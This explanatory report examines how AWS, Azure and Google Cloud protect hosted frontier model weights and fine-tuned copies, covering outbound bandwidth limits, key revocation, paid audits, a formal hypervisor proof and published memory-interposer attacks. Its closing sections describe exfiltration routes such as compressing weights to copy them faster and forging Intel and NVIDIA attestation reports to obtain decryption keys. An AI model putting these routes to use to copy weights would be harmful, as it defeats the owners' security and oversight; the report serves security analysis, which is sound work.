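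Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and at the lowest limit in the table, 3 TB would take about four weeks to steal. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the time, usually with some loss of quality.

A low bandwidth limit is hard to apply to a serving system because the system has to send out its answers. If a server produces 10,000 tokens a second and each takes about 4 bytes, the text alone needs 0.32 megabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would be enough for about 30 servers. A thousand servers would need 320 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the terabyte in about seven hours. A large service therefore needs limits on individual servers or small groups, and a way to detect unusual traffic.

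Anthropic hoped that its outbound limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. It hasn't published the limits. Whether a copy on Bedrock has similar protection depends on AWS, which doesn't mention outbound limits in its main descriptions of how it protects hosted models. Outbound limits also don't stop someone from removing a drive or copying the weights inside the building.

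### Is it safer to have no emergency entrance?

Leaving out the emergency login, as AWS did on its Nitro servers, protects the weights but makes some faults harder to repair.

The usual reasons for allowing emergency access are weaker for model weights than for most data. If a bank's database starts corrupting its records, an engineer who gets in quickly might save information that exists nowhere else. But Anthropic has its own copies of Claude, so a host that loses its copy can get another. The host can also usually replace a faulty server without finding out exactly what went wrong.

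A fault that affects every server is harder to deal with. The host can roll back the serving software, but that won't help if the cause is a new kind of request that the old version also can't handle. Engineers then have to reproduce the fault elsewhere while customers wait. They may also be tempted to rush a fix through review, and a rushed update to software that can read the weights might be more dangerous than a supervised login.

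The best reason to keep emergency access is to investigate a break-in. Investigators often want to examine a machine's memory before anyone turns it off, which may be impossible if nobody can access the machine. That memory also contains the weights, so a strict limit on outbound data would force investigators to examine it inside the secure system rather than copy it out.

For many other faults, the host could erase the faulty server's memory and restart it with software that includes a login. The altered server would fail attestation, so the key service would withhold the key to the weights. Engineers could then test the processors, network and GPUs freely. They would still need another method for faults that occur only when the model is running, but fewer people would have a reason to request access to the weights.

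I think nobody should be able to log in to a host's machines that hold frontier weights, as long as the host has spare servers and a fast, properly reviewed way to update them. A stolen model can't be taken back, which makes theft worse than an expensive hour-long outage that the host can end.

Anthropic is testing how much harder even stricter isolation would make its work. In 2025 it said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, according to its published roadmap. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, though without matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It didn't say whether this would include any copies in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's data centres.

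## Who holds a customer's fine-tuned copy of a closed model?

The cloud host holds the fine-tuned copy, which is a version of a provider's model trained further on a customer's own examples. On all three clouds, the customer can use and delete the copy, but the host controls the storage.

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a closed model on 5,000 past claims. The resulting copy contains the provider's secret weights, so the provider doesn't want the insurer to take it. It also contains traces of the claims, which gives the insurer a reason to keep it from the provider. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that fine-tuned models can repeat some of their training data in their answers, and advises customers to filter out confidential material before training. Leaving the copy with the cloud host addresses both concerns, but the host then holds both companies' secrets.

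### Full copies and adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. The result is as big as the original, and the same weights mix the provider's work with the effects of the customer's data. The alternative is to freeze the original weights and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The host combines the two sets when the model runs.

A common kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), works on the large grids of numbers, or matrices, that make up most of a language model. If W is one of these matrices and x is the list of numbers going into it, the model normally calculates Wx. With an adapter it calculates

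Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are two much thinner matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, they contain 262,144 weights between them, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up about 4 GB, compared with 1,000 GB for a full copy.

W is the same for every customer, so the host can keep one base model in memory and apply the right adapter to each request. Storing full copies for a thousand insurers would take 1,000 TB, while storing their adapters and the base model would take about 5 TB. Each full copy would also be worth stealing for the provider's weights alone. A thief who took only an adapter couldn't run the provider's model with it, but one who also had access to the base model could attach the adapter and try to get the model to repeat the claims.

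Google tunes Gemini with adapters. Its tuning jobs have a setting for adapter size, and Google Cloud says its reinforcement learning option, which trains a model on scores for the model's answers, updates a LoRA (low-rank) adapter. Microsoft says Azure also uses a low-rank method to tune OpenAI's models. AWS refers only to "custom model artifacts", which could mean an adapter or a full copy of the model.

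### A fine-tuning job on Bedrock

The July 2026 version of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one closed model from an outside company, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. To tune it, the insurer would have put a file of examples in its own Amazon S3 storage. It would then have named the base model, the file and a role that lets Bedrock read the file, but it wouldn't have supplied any code to run next to the weights.

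AWS doesn't say where the training runs. It most likely runs in the model deployment account, because AWS's copy of the provider's software there includes the training software. AWS also doesn't say whether the training machines allow logins. Its promise of zero operator access for Mantle covers inference, so it may not extend to training.

When the job ends, Bedrock puts performance figures in the insurer's storage and the tuned model in an S3 bucket that AWS controls. AWS says it doesn't keep the training data afterwards or distribute it to third parties.

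By default AWS encrypts the tuned model with a key of its own, which the insurer can't see or audit. The insurer can choose to use its own key in KMS, AWS's key service, instead. It gives Bedrock a grant, which is permission to ask KMS for certain operations with that key:

1. Bedrock asks KMS for a data key. KMS returns one, along with a version encrypted under the insurer's key.
2. Bedrock encrypts the model's files with the data key and keeps the encrypted version of that key.
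3. To read the files again, Bedrock sends the encrypted data key to KMS, which decrypts it if Bedrock still has permission.

This main grant lasts until the insurer deletes the model. For a single long task, such as training or copying, Bedrock creates a narrower secondary grant that ends with the task. AWS also recommends adding a condition to the key's policy that limits the key to requests made through Bedrock.

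In storage, AWS holds the encrypted file but needs the insurer's permission to decrypt it, because the insurer controls the key. If Bedrock keeps full copies, that key encrypts a complete set of Anthropic's weights, which is safe for Anthropic only because the insurer can't reach the file. The separation ends when Bedrock decrypts the model to run it. The insurer's audit log records each time Bedrock used the key, but not what happened to the model after decryption.

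### Sharing, copying and deleting

Many companies develop software in one AWS account and run it for the public in another, but a tuned model is at first available only in the account and Region where the customer made it. AWS's *Share a model for another account to use* explains that the customer can share the model only with an account in the same AWS organization, a group of accounts under common management, and that the recipient must copy the model before using it. The insurer could therefore pass its model from its developers to its claims department, but not to a company outside the organization.

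Customers can also copy a model to another Region to be closer to users or have a spare. According to AWS's *Bridging the gap between development and production*, the recipient's role needs permission to decrypt the original, and the recipient can encrypt the copy under a different key. AWS moves the files at the customer's request, and the customer never receives them. AWS doesn't document any way to download a tuned model.

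This protects the provider, but the insurer can't keep a backup outside Amazon or move its tuned model to another cloud. If it wanted to leave, it could take its training examples and start again with a different model.

### What happens when the insurer revokes its key

Suppose the insurer learns that someone has broken into its AWS account, and the insurer wants to stop all use of the tuned model. It can revoke Bedrock's grant or change the key's policy. AWS says that Bedrock then "won't be able to access the custom model", so Bedrock should be unable to load the model onto another machine or copy it again.

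AWS doesn't explain what happens to a copy that is already running, whose weights Bedrock has decrypted. Bedrock might block requests to it through a separate check, which stores a small piece of encrypted text with each model and tests whether the role asking to use the model can decrypt it. The test should fail if the insurer takes away that role's permission, even while the weights are in memory, but the role might still pass if the insurer revokes only Bedrock's grant. The safest course would be to remove both permissions and delete any running deployment.

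If the claims department encrypted its copy under its own key, revoking the developers' key should not affect that copy, so copies have to be dealt with separately.

Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* is clearer about running copies. After a customer revokes its key, it can't tune new models or deploy existing ones, but tuned models already deployed "continue to operate and serve traffic" until the customer deletes the deployments. If an insurer on Azure only revoked its key, the intruder would still have a working model. Microsoft also says it encrypts tuned models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", so the customer's key matters less once the model is in use.

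Google's tuning jobs accept a customer's key too, but Google doesn't say in its tuning guide what happens after the customer revokes it.

### How Google keeps adapters separate

Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* gives the fullest public description of who holds a customer's fine-tuned model on any of the three clouds. Its details date from July 2023, but Google's current tuning guide still links to it.

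Google creates a separate "tenant project" for each customer's project. Virtual machines there load the frozen base model and the customer's examples, train an adapter and save it in a storage bucket reserved for that customer. When the customer sends a request, the service fetches the adapter and sends it to the base model along with the prompt. The base model uses the adapter for that request only and stays unchanged. Google caches recently used adapters to save time, so revoking a key might not take effect immediately.

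The base model's weights are therefore on the training machines in each customer's tenant project. The design is safe for Google only if customers can't log in to those machines, and the white paper doesn't state that they can't. Google's staff need a business reason for access, such as an outage or a request for help, and Google logs their access.

Customers get a model entry and an address for requests, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. A tuning job can also save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, each with its own address. An insurer that wanted to remove every trace of its claims would have to delete the checkpoints too. Adapters are small, so an attacker who exploited a flaw like the 2024 one in Vertex AI could steal them quickly.

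Customers who fine-tune Gemini with reinforcement learning can write their own Python program to score its answers. Google runs the program in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach. Scoring requires only the answers, so the program doesn't need to run near the weights, but Google has to make sure it can't escape the sandbox.

### Can the provider inspect or withdraw a tuned copy?

Google both provides and hosts Gemini, so no outside company needs access to a customer's tuned weights. On Azure, OpenAI provides its models and Microsoft hosts them. Microsoft promises that OpenAI doesn't receive customers' training data and that a tuned model is exclusively for the customer's use. It doesn't explicitly say that OpenAI can't examine the tuned weights, but it runs the models without any connection to OpenAI's services, so OpenAI would presumably need Microsoft's help to examine them.

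Microsoft can block a customer's tuned model from being deployed on Azure. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, even by accident, so Microsoft tests tuned models for harmful answers and decides whether each can be deployed. It says it logs only that result. For models that customers use through an API without managing servers, Microsoft says explicitly that tuned versions can't be downloaded, so a customer whose version failed the test couldn't run it elsewhere.

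On Bedrock, Anthropic can't enter the account to inspect a tuned Claude, but it can have the base model retired. An adapter works only with the base weights it was trained on, so retiring those weights makes the adapter unusable. A full copy could technically keep running, but AWS applies the same retirement rules to all customised models.

### When the base model retires

Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before September 2026, a model becomes "Legacy" at least six months before it shuts down. From then on, customers can't start new tuning jobs, but existing tuned models keep working. The provider may raise prices after three months, and customers who don't use the model for 15 days may lose access. After the shutdown date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider.

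AWS moved Claude 3 Haiku to Legacy status on 10 March 2026 in Oregon, the only Region where customers could tune it, and shut it down there on 10 September. New tuning jobs should have stopped in March, but AWS's list of models for tuning still included it in July. AWS doesn't say whether it deletes tuned weights after a shutdown. If the insurer had tuned Claude 3 Haiku, it could no longer use its tuned model without a private arrangement, and it couldn't recreate it.

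By November, every outside company's model on the July list was either Legacy or shut down. Unless AWS has since added others, customers can start ordinary fine-tuning jobs only on Amazon's own models, such as Nova.

Azure allows much more time. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule set the retirement of the ordinary version of GPT-4.1 for 14 October 2026. Existing customers could keep fine-tuning new versions until at least April 2027 and using them until October 2027. Microsoft must therefore keep GPT-4.1's weights on its machines for a year after most customers lose access to the model.

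OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning on its own platform. It will restrict customers' ability to create tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will work until their base models are deprecated, according to an email quoted in a customer's post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning and uses this as a selling point. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) promised existing customers more time and advertised tuning of those two models "only on Microsoft Foundry".

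Google's tuned models seem to expire with their base models. Cristobal reported in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model* that Google's website gave a tuned model the same end date as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reply on Google's forum didn't confirm or deny this. In the forum thread *Vertex*, a customer quoted an earlier email from Google saying that Gemini 1.0 Pro would end "including all fine-tuned versions". Google has offered an automated way to move a tuned model to a newer base, which Google Cloud's *Method* describes. This presumably requires retraining, because an old adapter wouldn't fit the new weights.

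| | Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Azure | Gemini on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the tuned copy | Undisclosed | Low-rank adapter | Adapter |
| Where it is stored | S3 bucket that AWS controls | Azure Storage, in the customer's region | Storage reserved for the customer in a tenant project (2023) |
| After the customer revokes its key | Bedrock can't access the stored model; effect on running copies undisclosed | Running copies continue until deleted | Not stated in the tuning guide |
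| After the base model retires | Requests fail, unless the provider agrees otherwise | Tuned copies work for about another year | Tuned copies seem to expire too |

Most of the models that customers can tune are not the most valuable ones. Microsoft's June schedule listed six tunable OpenAI models, none newer than April 2025. Google Cloud says tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, but Google doesn't mention tuning in its launch notes for the more capable Gemini 4 models. Tuned copies therefore seem to add little risk to the newest frontier weights, at least through these public services.

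### Custom Model Import

Bedrock can also run a model that the customer already has. If the insurer tuned one of Meta's Llama models on its own computers, it could use Custom Model Import to run the result on Bedrock. Because Llama's weights are public, the insurer's tuning would be the only secret in the model.

The insurer puts the weights in its S3 storage and gives Bedrock a role that can read them. Bedrock copies them into an AWS account that it manages and encrypts them, using the insurer's own key if the insurer chooses. AWS's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* describes a setup in which one team trains the model and another runs it from a separate account. The second team's role can read and list the first team's files but not change them, and only Bedrock's import jobs can use that role.

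AWS doesn't need to stop the insurer from taking these weights, because the insurer still has the original. The insurer can therefore delete the hosted copy or revoke its key without losing the model, and can move to another cloud. Bedrock's sharing feature doesn't work for imported models, so each account has to import its own copy.

Like Anthropic, the insurer now relies on AWS to protect weights it owns. But the insurer can withhold the key to the stored copy, a right AWS hasn't described for Anthropic.

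## What have independent reviewers examined?

Outside reviewers have examined the design of Amazon's Nitro servers, a Google service for private AI requests, and many of the cloud companies' routine security procedures. None seems to have published a review of how a host protects the weights of another company's frontier model. Some of these reviews are still relevant because the same servers and procedures protect both weights and prompts.

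### NCC Group's review of Nitro

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022, and NCC Group published its findings on 3 May 2023. Redford's *Public Report* (2023) describes the work as an architecture review that focused on specific claims about Nitro's APIs, the commands through which AWS's staff administer the servers. Liguori lists seven claims that the review confirmed for production servers:

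1. No AWS employee has a way to log in to the server.
2. No administrative command can access customer content on the server.
3. No employee has a way to access customer content on the server's own disks or on encrypted network disks.
4. No employee has a way to access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every administrative command requires proof of identity and permission.
6. AWS logs every use of these commands.
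7. The server runs only tested and signed software from an automated deployment service, and no employee can put code on it directly.

The report's main finding is that "as a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps" that would undermine these claims. This finding is limited to the design because the reviewers read design documents and interviewed engineers, but didn't attack a server or check that its code matched the design. A server designed without a login might still have a bug that lets someone in. The reviewers also gave no assurance about later changes of policy.

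If the claims are true, the weights are as well protected as any other file. But the claims are about the people who maintain the server, not the Bedrock engineers who control its virtual machines.

The review also came too early to cover Bedrock, which became generally available in September 2023, or Mantle, which AWS announced in December 2025. None of the seven claims mentions GPUs or other accelerators. AWS explicitly extended its promise to them in 2024. It has since changed the hypervisor and added attestation for ordinary virtual machines.

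AWS still relies heavily on the review. Wilson's 2026 slides say that NCC Group affirmed "all Nitro System security claims", but the review was narrower and focused on administrative commands. The slides list the review as one of four items of "independent validation". The other three are two AWS white papers and AWS's service terms, which customers can enforce but which aren't independent evidence.

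Trail of Bits, an American security firm, looked at a related product, Amazon's isolated enclaves, from the customer's side. Its *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises anyone building on them to account for AWS being "a centralized point of trust". This is compatible with NCC Group's finding, which concerns individual employees and not AWS as a company.

### What AWS has proved about its newest hypervisor

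The strongest technical evidence for any of the three clouds is a mathematical proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine, which is part of Amazon's hypervisor. AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and released it in June 2026.

The original Nitro hypervisor kept virtual machines apart, but it contained device drivers, business logic and other features that made it hard to verify formally. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, AWS moved the isolation work into a small new component, the isolation engine. The rest of the hypervisor still controls when virtual machines are created, run or moved, but it can no longer access their memory directly and must go through the engine, which checks each request.

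The engine mainly controls the tables that translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into the server's physical addresses. If no entry in the table for a bank's virtual machine points to the memory holding Claude's weights, that machine can't read them. The engine also wipes memory before giving it to another virtual machine.

AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and described mathematically what each operation should do. For example, when a virtual processor that is already on sends a request to turn itself on, the engine must return a particular error and change nothing else. AWS then used a program called Isabelle/HOL to check every step of a proof that the code behaves as described for all possible inputs, whereas testing can try only some of them.

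The proof also shows that the code always finishes, never crashes and never reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Two further results directly address isolation by showing that operations on one virtual machine can't alter another's private data (integrity) or reveal it (confidentiality).

AWS defines confidentiality through a property called noninterference. For example, two servers might each run one virtual machine for Claude and another for a bank, and differ only in that Claude's machine holds the real weights on the first server and zeros on the second. At the start, everything visible to the bank's machine is the same on both servers. If that is still true after the engine performs an operation, the operation has revealed nothing about the weights. An operation that copied a single bit of the weights to a place the bank could read would fail this test, because that bit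 might be 1 on the first server and 0 on the second. The definition allows for specific kinds of information that a virtual machine has to disclose.

### Which code and which servers the proof covers

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced for AWS's proof team that the engine behaved as specified "for all operations", and that the models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines. By 2026 they had grown to about 330,000 lines, but AWS described their coverage more narrowly. In a conference abstract about the project, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list as covered the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility functions and part of the error handling. The proofs did not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals to a virtual machine that a device needs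 attention.

The gap in device management matters for AI because servers usually connect GPUs and similar accelerators as PCI devices. A faulty device assignment could expose the weights even if the engine kept the main processor's memory perfectly separate.

Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine also runs only on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor. The first of these servers, M9g and M9gd, are for ordinary computing. AWS serves frontier models on machines with accelerators, so the proof probably doesn't apply to the servers that run Claude or GPT on Bedrock.

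The proof depends on assumptions even for the code it covers. AWS proved results about Rust source code, so it has to assume that the compiler translates that code correctly into processor instructions. It also assumes that the hardware works as specified, so a processor flaw could leak data even if the proof is correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which explains a similar proof about a small operating-system core, warns that no proof gives "absolute guarantees about the physical world". The seL4 team also assumes that Isabelle, the program that checks its proof, does so correctly, but considers an error there very unlikely because only a small part of Isabelle has to be right.

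The seL4 project is a good reason to take this kind of work seriously. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon Science article about the proof software, reports that seL4's developers have seen no bugs in the verified parts of their code. They still test the parts and assumptions that the proof doesn't cover.

### Who has checked the proof

Isabelle has checked the logic, but a person has to judge whether the definitions capture what customers care about. If AWS's model had omitted a route between virtual machines, Isabelle would still accept the proof. AWS's own team wrote both the definitions and the proof.

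AWS published the general-purpose proof tools in 2025. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a tutorial at a programming-language conference where attendees worked through examples from the project, but the tutorial was not an audit. In June 2026, Saidi said AWS planned to let third parties review the engine's source code and proofs.

Such a review would be unusually easy to start, because an ordinary laptop could run an earlier version, about a quarter of a million lines long, in half an hour. Experts would need much longer to read the definitions and compare them with the real hardware.

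Even a complete proof that the engine isolates virtual machines from each other would not rule out theft of the weights by an altered serving program, an engineer with a login to the virtual machine or someone with permission to open the stored file. The proof also wouldn't show that a particular server is running the verified code, which AWS's start-up checks are supposed to ensure.

### Private AI Compute

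The most informative published review of a working AI service covers Google's Private AI Compute, which handles requests from phones. Google hired NCC Group in spring 2025 to review it. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work: 21 on the architecture, 20 on cryptography, 44 on particular components and 15 on a public summary.

NCC Group's reviewers had far more material for their Google report than was available in the Nitro review. According to the full report, they read all the code of the server that receives requests, as well as internal documents and access rules. But Google excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform from the review, so the reviewers didn't examine the hardware protection that much of the service depends on.

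NCC Group reported 11 problems. It rated three as medium risk, four as low risk, and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk problems would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory and disrupt the service. The third was that someone who compared the times of events on different servers might work out who had sent a request, despite a relay that hides users' internet addresses.

Google said it was working on the two memory problems. It called the timing attack theoretical because many people use the service at once and their requests are hard to separate. The report listed all 11 problems as "reported", so it doesn't establish that Google had fixed them. Google says it later fixed a tool for checking its public software ledger. NCC Group had been able to make the tool display a fake entry as valid.

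None of this work was about keeping weights secret, since Google owns Gemini. But three of the checks would matter just as much for a hosted model:

- **Crash files.** When a program crashes, a computer often saves a copy of its memory, which on a serving machine could include the weights. Google deliberately crashed three programs while the reviewers watched over a shared screen, and no such file appeared. The model-serving program did have two settings that allowed a remote version of the feature. Google said it used them to collect only technical details, not the contents of memory.
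- **Administrative access.** Google applies looser rules while it repairs a machine and stricter ones once the service is running. NCC Group found the rules appropriate but didn't analyse how Google enforces them.
- **Outgoing connections.** The reviewers looked briefly at more than 370 connections to other internal services. The lists of permitted connections guard against accidental leaks, but Google acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore them.

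NCC Group concluded that users would have strong protection from a dishonest insider at Google, but that their data could still get out if Google "as a whole organization" wanted it to. Google's central management system could, for instance, authorise an altered server that kept a copy of each request.

NCC Group considered this unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the data and could always build in a hidden way to get the data out. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's weights on Google's TPUs. It is less persuasive for a confidential GPU, because NVIDIA makes the chip and Google would need to defeat NVIDIA's protection.

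Outsiders could not repeat the review on their own, because checking which software the service ran required access to Google's internal systems at the time. Google promised to commission more audits. Trail of Bits completed at least one more in September 2026, on the service's "secure server-side memory", according to the list of related work beside Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025).

### Other reviews of Google's and Microsoft's systems

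Outside reviewers have also examined Google products that a model provider could use to protect weights, including Confidential Space, the protected environment for sharing sensitive data and models. Gazdag (2022), in *Public Report*, says that NCC Group had source code for several components and found no vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. NCC Group also reviewed a newer version, which added Intel's TDX and an attestation checker from Intel. Its *Public Report* on that version describes mostly dynamic testing, which examines a system while it runs. The reviewers tested Google's production system in spring 2025, with some unreleased features turned on.

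A third review concerned encrypted storage, where a host might keep weights before loading them. NCC Group (2024) examined Google's Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk, a type of network disk. Under this design, the key that encrypts the data can exist in readable form only in a secure key-management device or in a protected area on the machine that handles reads and writes. NCC Group reviewed documents but not source code, and left some details out of its report at Google's request.

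Microsoft has focused more on designs that others can inspect. It helped found Caliptra, the open root of trust, and hired NCC Group in 2023 to assess an early version. The review could reveal a design mistake before chipmakers copied it into millions of processors, but it wouldn't show how Microsoft sets up the servers that run Grok or whether an Azure engineer could read the weights. For Claude on Azure, Anthropic's customer guide doesn't mention any outside review or audit.

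### What SOC 2 auditors test

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditors assess them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and it can also cover availability, confidentiality and some other subjects. For a Type 1 report, the auditors assess the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually six months to a year.

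Suppose AWS's description says that a manager must approve each engineer's access to a Bedrock system. An auditor might pick 25 engineers who received access that year and ask to see the approvals. If one was missing, the report would record an exception. The auditor could test physical security the same way. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data-centre floor, and AWS revokes their access when they no longer need it. Auditors can compare a list of people who changed jobs with the door records.

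This evidence is useful because many thefts depend on an old account or an approval that nobody checked. The NCC Group review of Nitro examined a design at a single point in time, while a Type 2 audit checks whether people followed the rules over a period of months. But the auditor in this example wouldn't normally try to steal a model or ask whether 25 engineers were too many.

It is also unclear how much these audits cover model weights. The confidentiality criteria apply to information that the audited company has promised to protect, which could include another developer's model. AWS gives the full reports only to customers who accept a confidentiality agreement, so the public can't see whether any control mentions Claude or GPT.

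### What government authorisations test

The American government's authorisations are more demanding. FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, has a High level for civilian systems where a breach could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The Defense Department uses its own impact levels, and IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive but unclassified information.

For a traditional FedRAMP High authorisation, an independent assessor checks around 400 controls, including those on logins, audit logs, encryption and staff screening. The assessor also runs penetration tests, in which specialists attack the service with permission. Among other things, the specialists try to get from one customer's account into another's, or into the host's management systems. A customer who wanted to steal weights might try the same routes.

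On 25 June 2026, AWS announced FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval for OpenAI's GPT models and two other model families on Bedrock in its GovCloud Regions. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) says that Mantle runs these models with zero operator access. The approval may be the best sign that outsiders have examined Mantle at all. But AWS doesn't say in the announcement what the assessors tested, so the approval doesn't confirm that AWS engineers are unable to log in.

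The assessments also exist to protect the government's information, and a thief could copy GPT's weights without touching any agency's data. Most controls that protect that data would also make the theft harder, but an assessor has no particular reason to ask who can open the stored model file. An approval for GovCloud is also weak evidence of how well copies of the same model are protected in other Regions.

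### The case for paid reviews

There are reasons to doubt a review that the reviewed company paid for. The company chooses the reviewer, the scope and the time available. It can ask for details to stay private, and it might not publish an embarrassing result. A firm that wants more work from Google or AWS also has a reason to soften its criticism. This concern isn't purely theoretical, since NCC Group has reviewed several Google products.

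The best argument for paid reviews is that they let reviewers examine a system from the inside. An independent researcher can't read the code of Google's internal servers, interview Nitro's designers or ask to see what happens when a production program crashes. They might find a flaw from outside, but would struggle to rule out a whole class of access.

Paid reviewers also find serious problems. Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine the system that processes WhatsApp messages with AI, which uses AMD's protected virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees, and explains how these were fixed. A cloud host that used the same technology to protect weights could make similar mistakes,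 which a review could find before an attacker does.

NCC Group named the parts of Private AI Compute it didn't examine and the claims for which it had to take Google's word, so readers can discount the findings accordingly. A comparable review of Bedrock would be more useful for judging the safety of Claude's weights than another general promise, especially if it covered the stored files and the people who can approve new serving software.

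Outsiders can check more when a company publishes its software. Apple has done this most extensively, for its Private Cloud Compute service on Google's servers. Paid reviews are still needed, because publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read it.

### What the main claims rest on

In the table, "company's word" means the claim rests on the company's own description. The third column separates promises about customer data, such as prompts, from protection for weights.

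| Cloud | Claim | What it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Model providers can't enter the accounts that hold their models on Bedrock | Prompts and weights | Company's word |
| Amazon | No employee can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory | Prompts and weights | Paid design review from 2023, plus a contract term |
| Amazon | Virtual machines can't read each other's memory | Prompts and weights | AWS's machine-checked proof for part of the hypervisor on Graviton5 servers; company's word elsewhere |
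| Amazon | Mantle gives operators no access | Prompts explicitly, and weights on the serving machine in effect | Company's word; government approval for some models, with the tests undisclosed |
| Amazon | Bedrock follows its stated security procedures | Mainly customers' data | SOC audits and government assessments |
| Amazon | A rented machine is running the software its renter approved | Prompts and weights | Renters can check, if they trust Amazon's hypervisor and certificates |
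| Google | Third parties don't receive prompts sent to managed partner models | Prompts | Company's word |
| Google | Customers can't export the weights of self-deployed partner models | Weights | Company's word |
| Google | Production machines run only reviewed code | Prompts and weights | Company's word |
| Google | A dishonest insider can't read Private AI Compute requests | Prompts | Paid review of the design and some of the code |
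| Google | Confidential Space shuts out the machine's operator | Customers' data and models | Paid reviews, one with live testing; users can also check attestations |
| Google and Apple | Private Cloud Compute runs only software that Apple has approved | Prompts | Outsiders can inspect the software |
| Microsoft | Developers can't see prompts sent to models that Microsoft sells directly | Prompts | Company's word |
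| Microsoft | Azure follows its stated security procedures | Mainly customers' data | Audits under Azure's compliance programmes |
| Microsoft | Engineers need the customer's approval under Lockbox, outside emergencies and other exceptions | Customers' data | Customers can check their own request logs; company's word for the rest |
| Microsoft | Azure's servers run only authorised firmware | Prompts and weights | Company's word, although outsiders can inspect Caliptra's design |

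## What have attacks and security flaws shown?

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of frontier weights from Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. But researchers have broken the kinds of trusted execution environment that Google and Microsoft sell, and the software that separates customers on shared GPU servers. In 2023, intruders used a stolen key to get past Microsoft's login system. Few of these attacks targeted model weights, so how much they matter for a hosted copy of Claude or GPT depends on which protections that copy relies on.

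### Circuit boards that defeat memory encryption

A confidential virtual machine encrypts the data it keeps in the server's main memory. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on this encryption. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker plugs in between a memory module and its slot.

The Battering RAM attack uses a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with the University of Birmingham. The device changes the signals between processor and memory so that an attacker can reach protected areas without leaving a trace. The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads these signals. Its second-hand parts cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers extracted the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports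 in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Both attacks work only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers disclosed on 28 October 2025, works on the DDR5 memory in newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the way these processors encrypt data. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an eavesdropper can tell when a value recurs. The researchers worked out the private key by watching for repeats while Intel's software signed a report. The attack takes three minutes, but the attacker also has to control the server's operating system, as Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

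Chuang and colleagues could use that key to forge a report from Intel's TDX, the processor feature that many confidential GPU servers depend on. They could also present a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. Together, the two reports let them pass NVIDIA's confidential computing check while running programs without any protection. The attack worked without breaking the GPU because the software they tested didn't verify that the GPU and the processor were in the same machine.

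If Anthropic's key service released the key for Claude's weights to any machine with valid Intel and NVIDIA reports, an attacker with one extracted Intel key could meet both conditions from an unprotected server. The attacker would then need only the encrypted weights, which the cloud host already stores.

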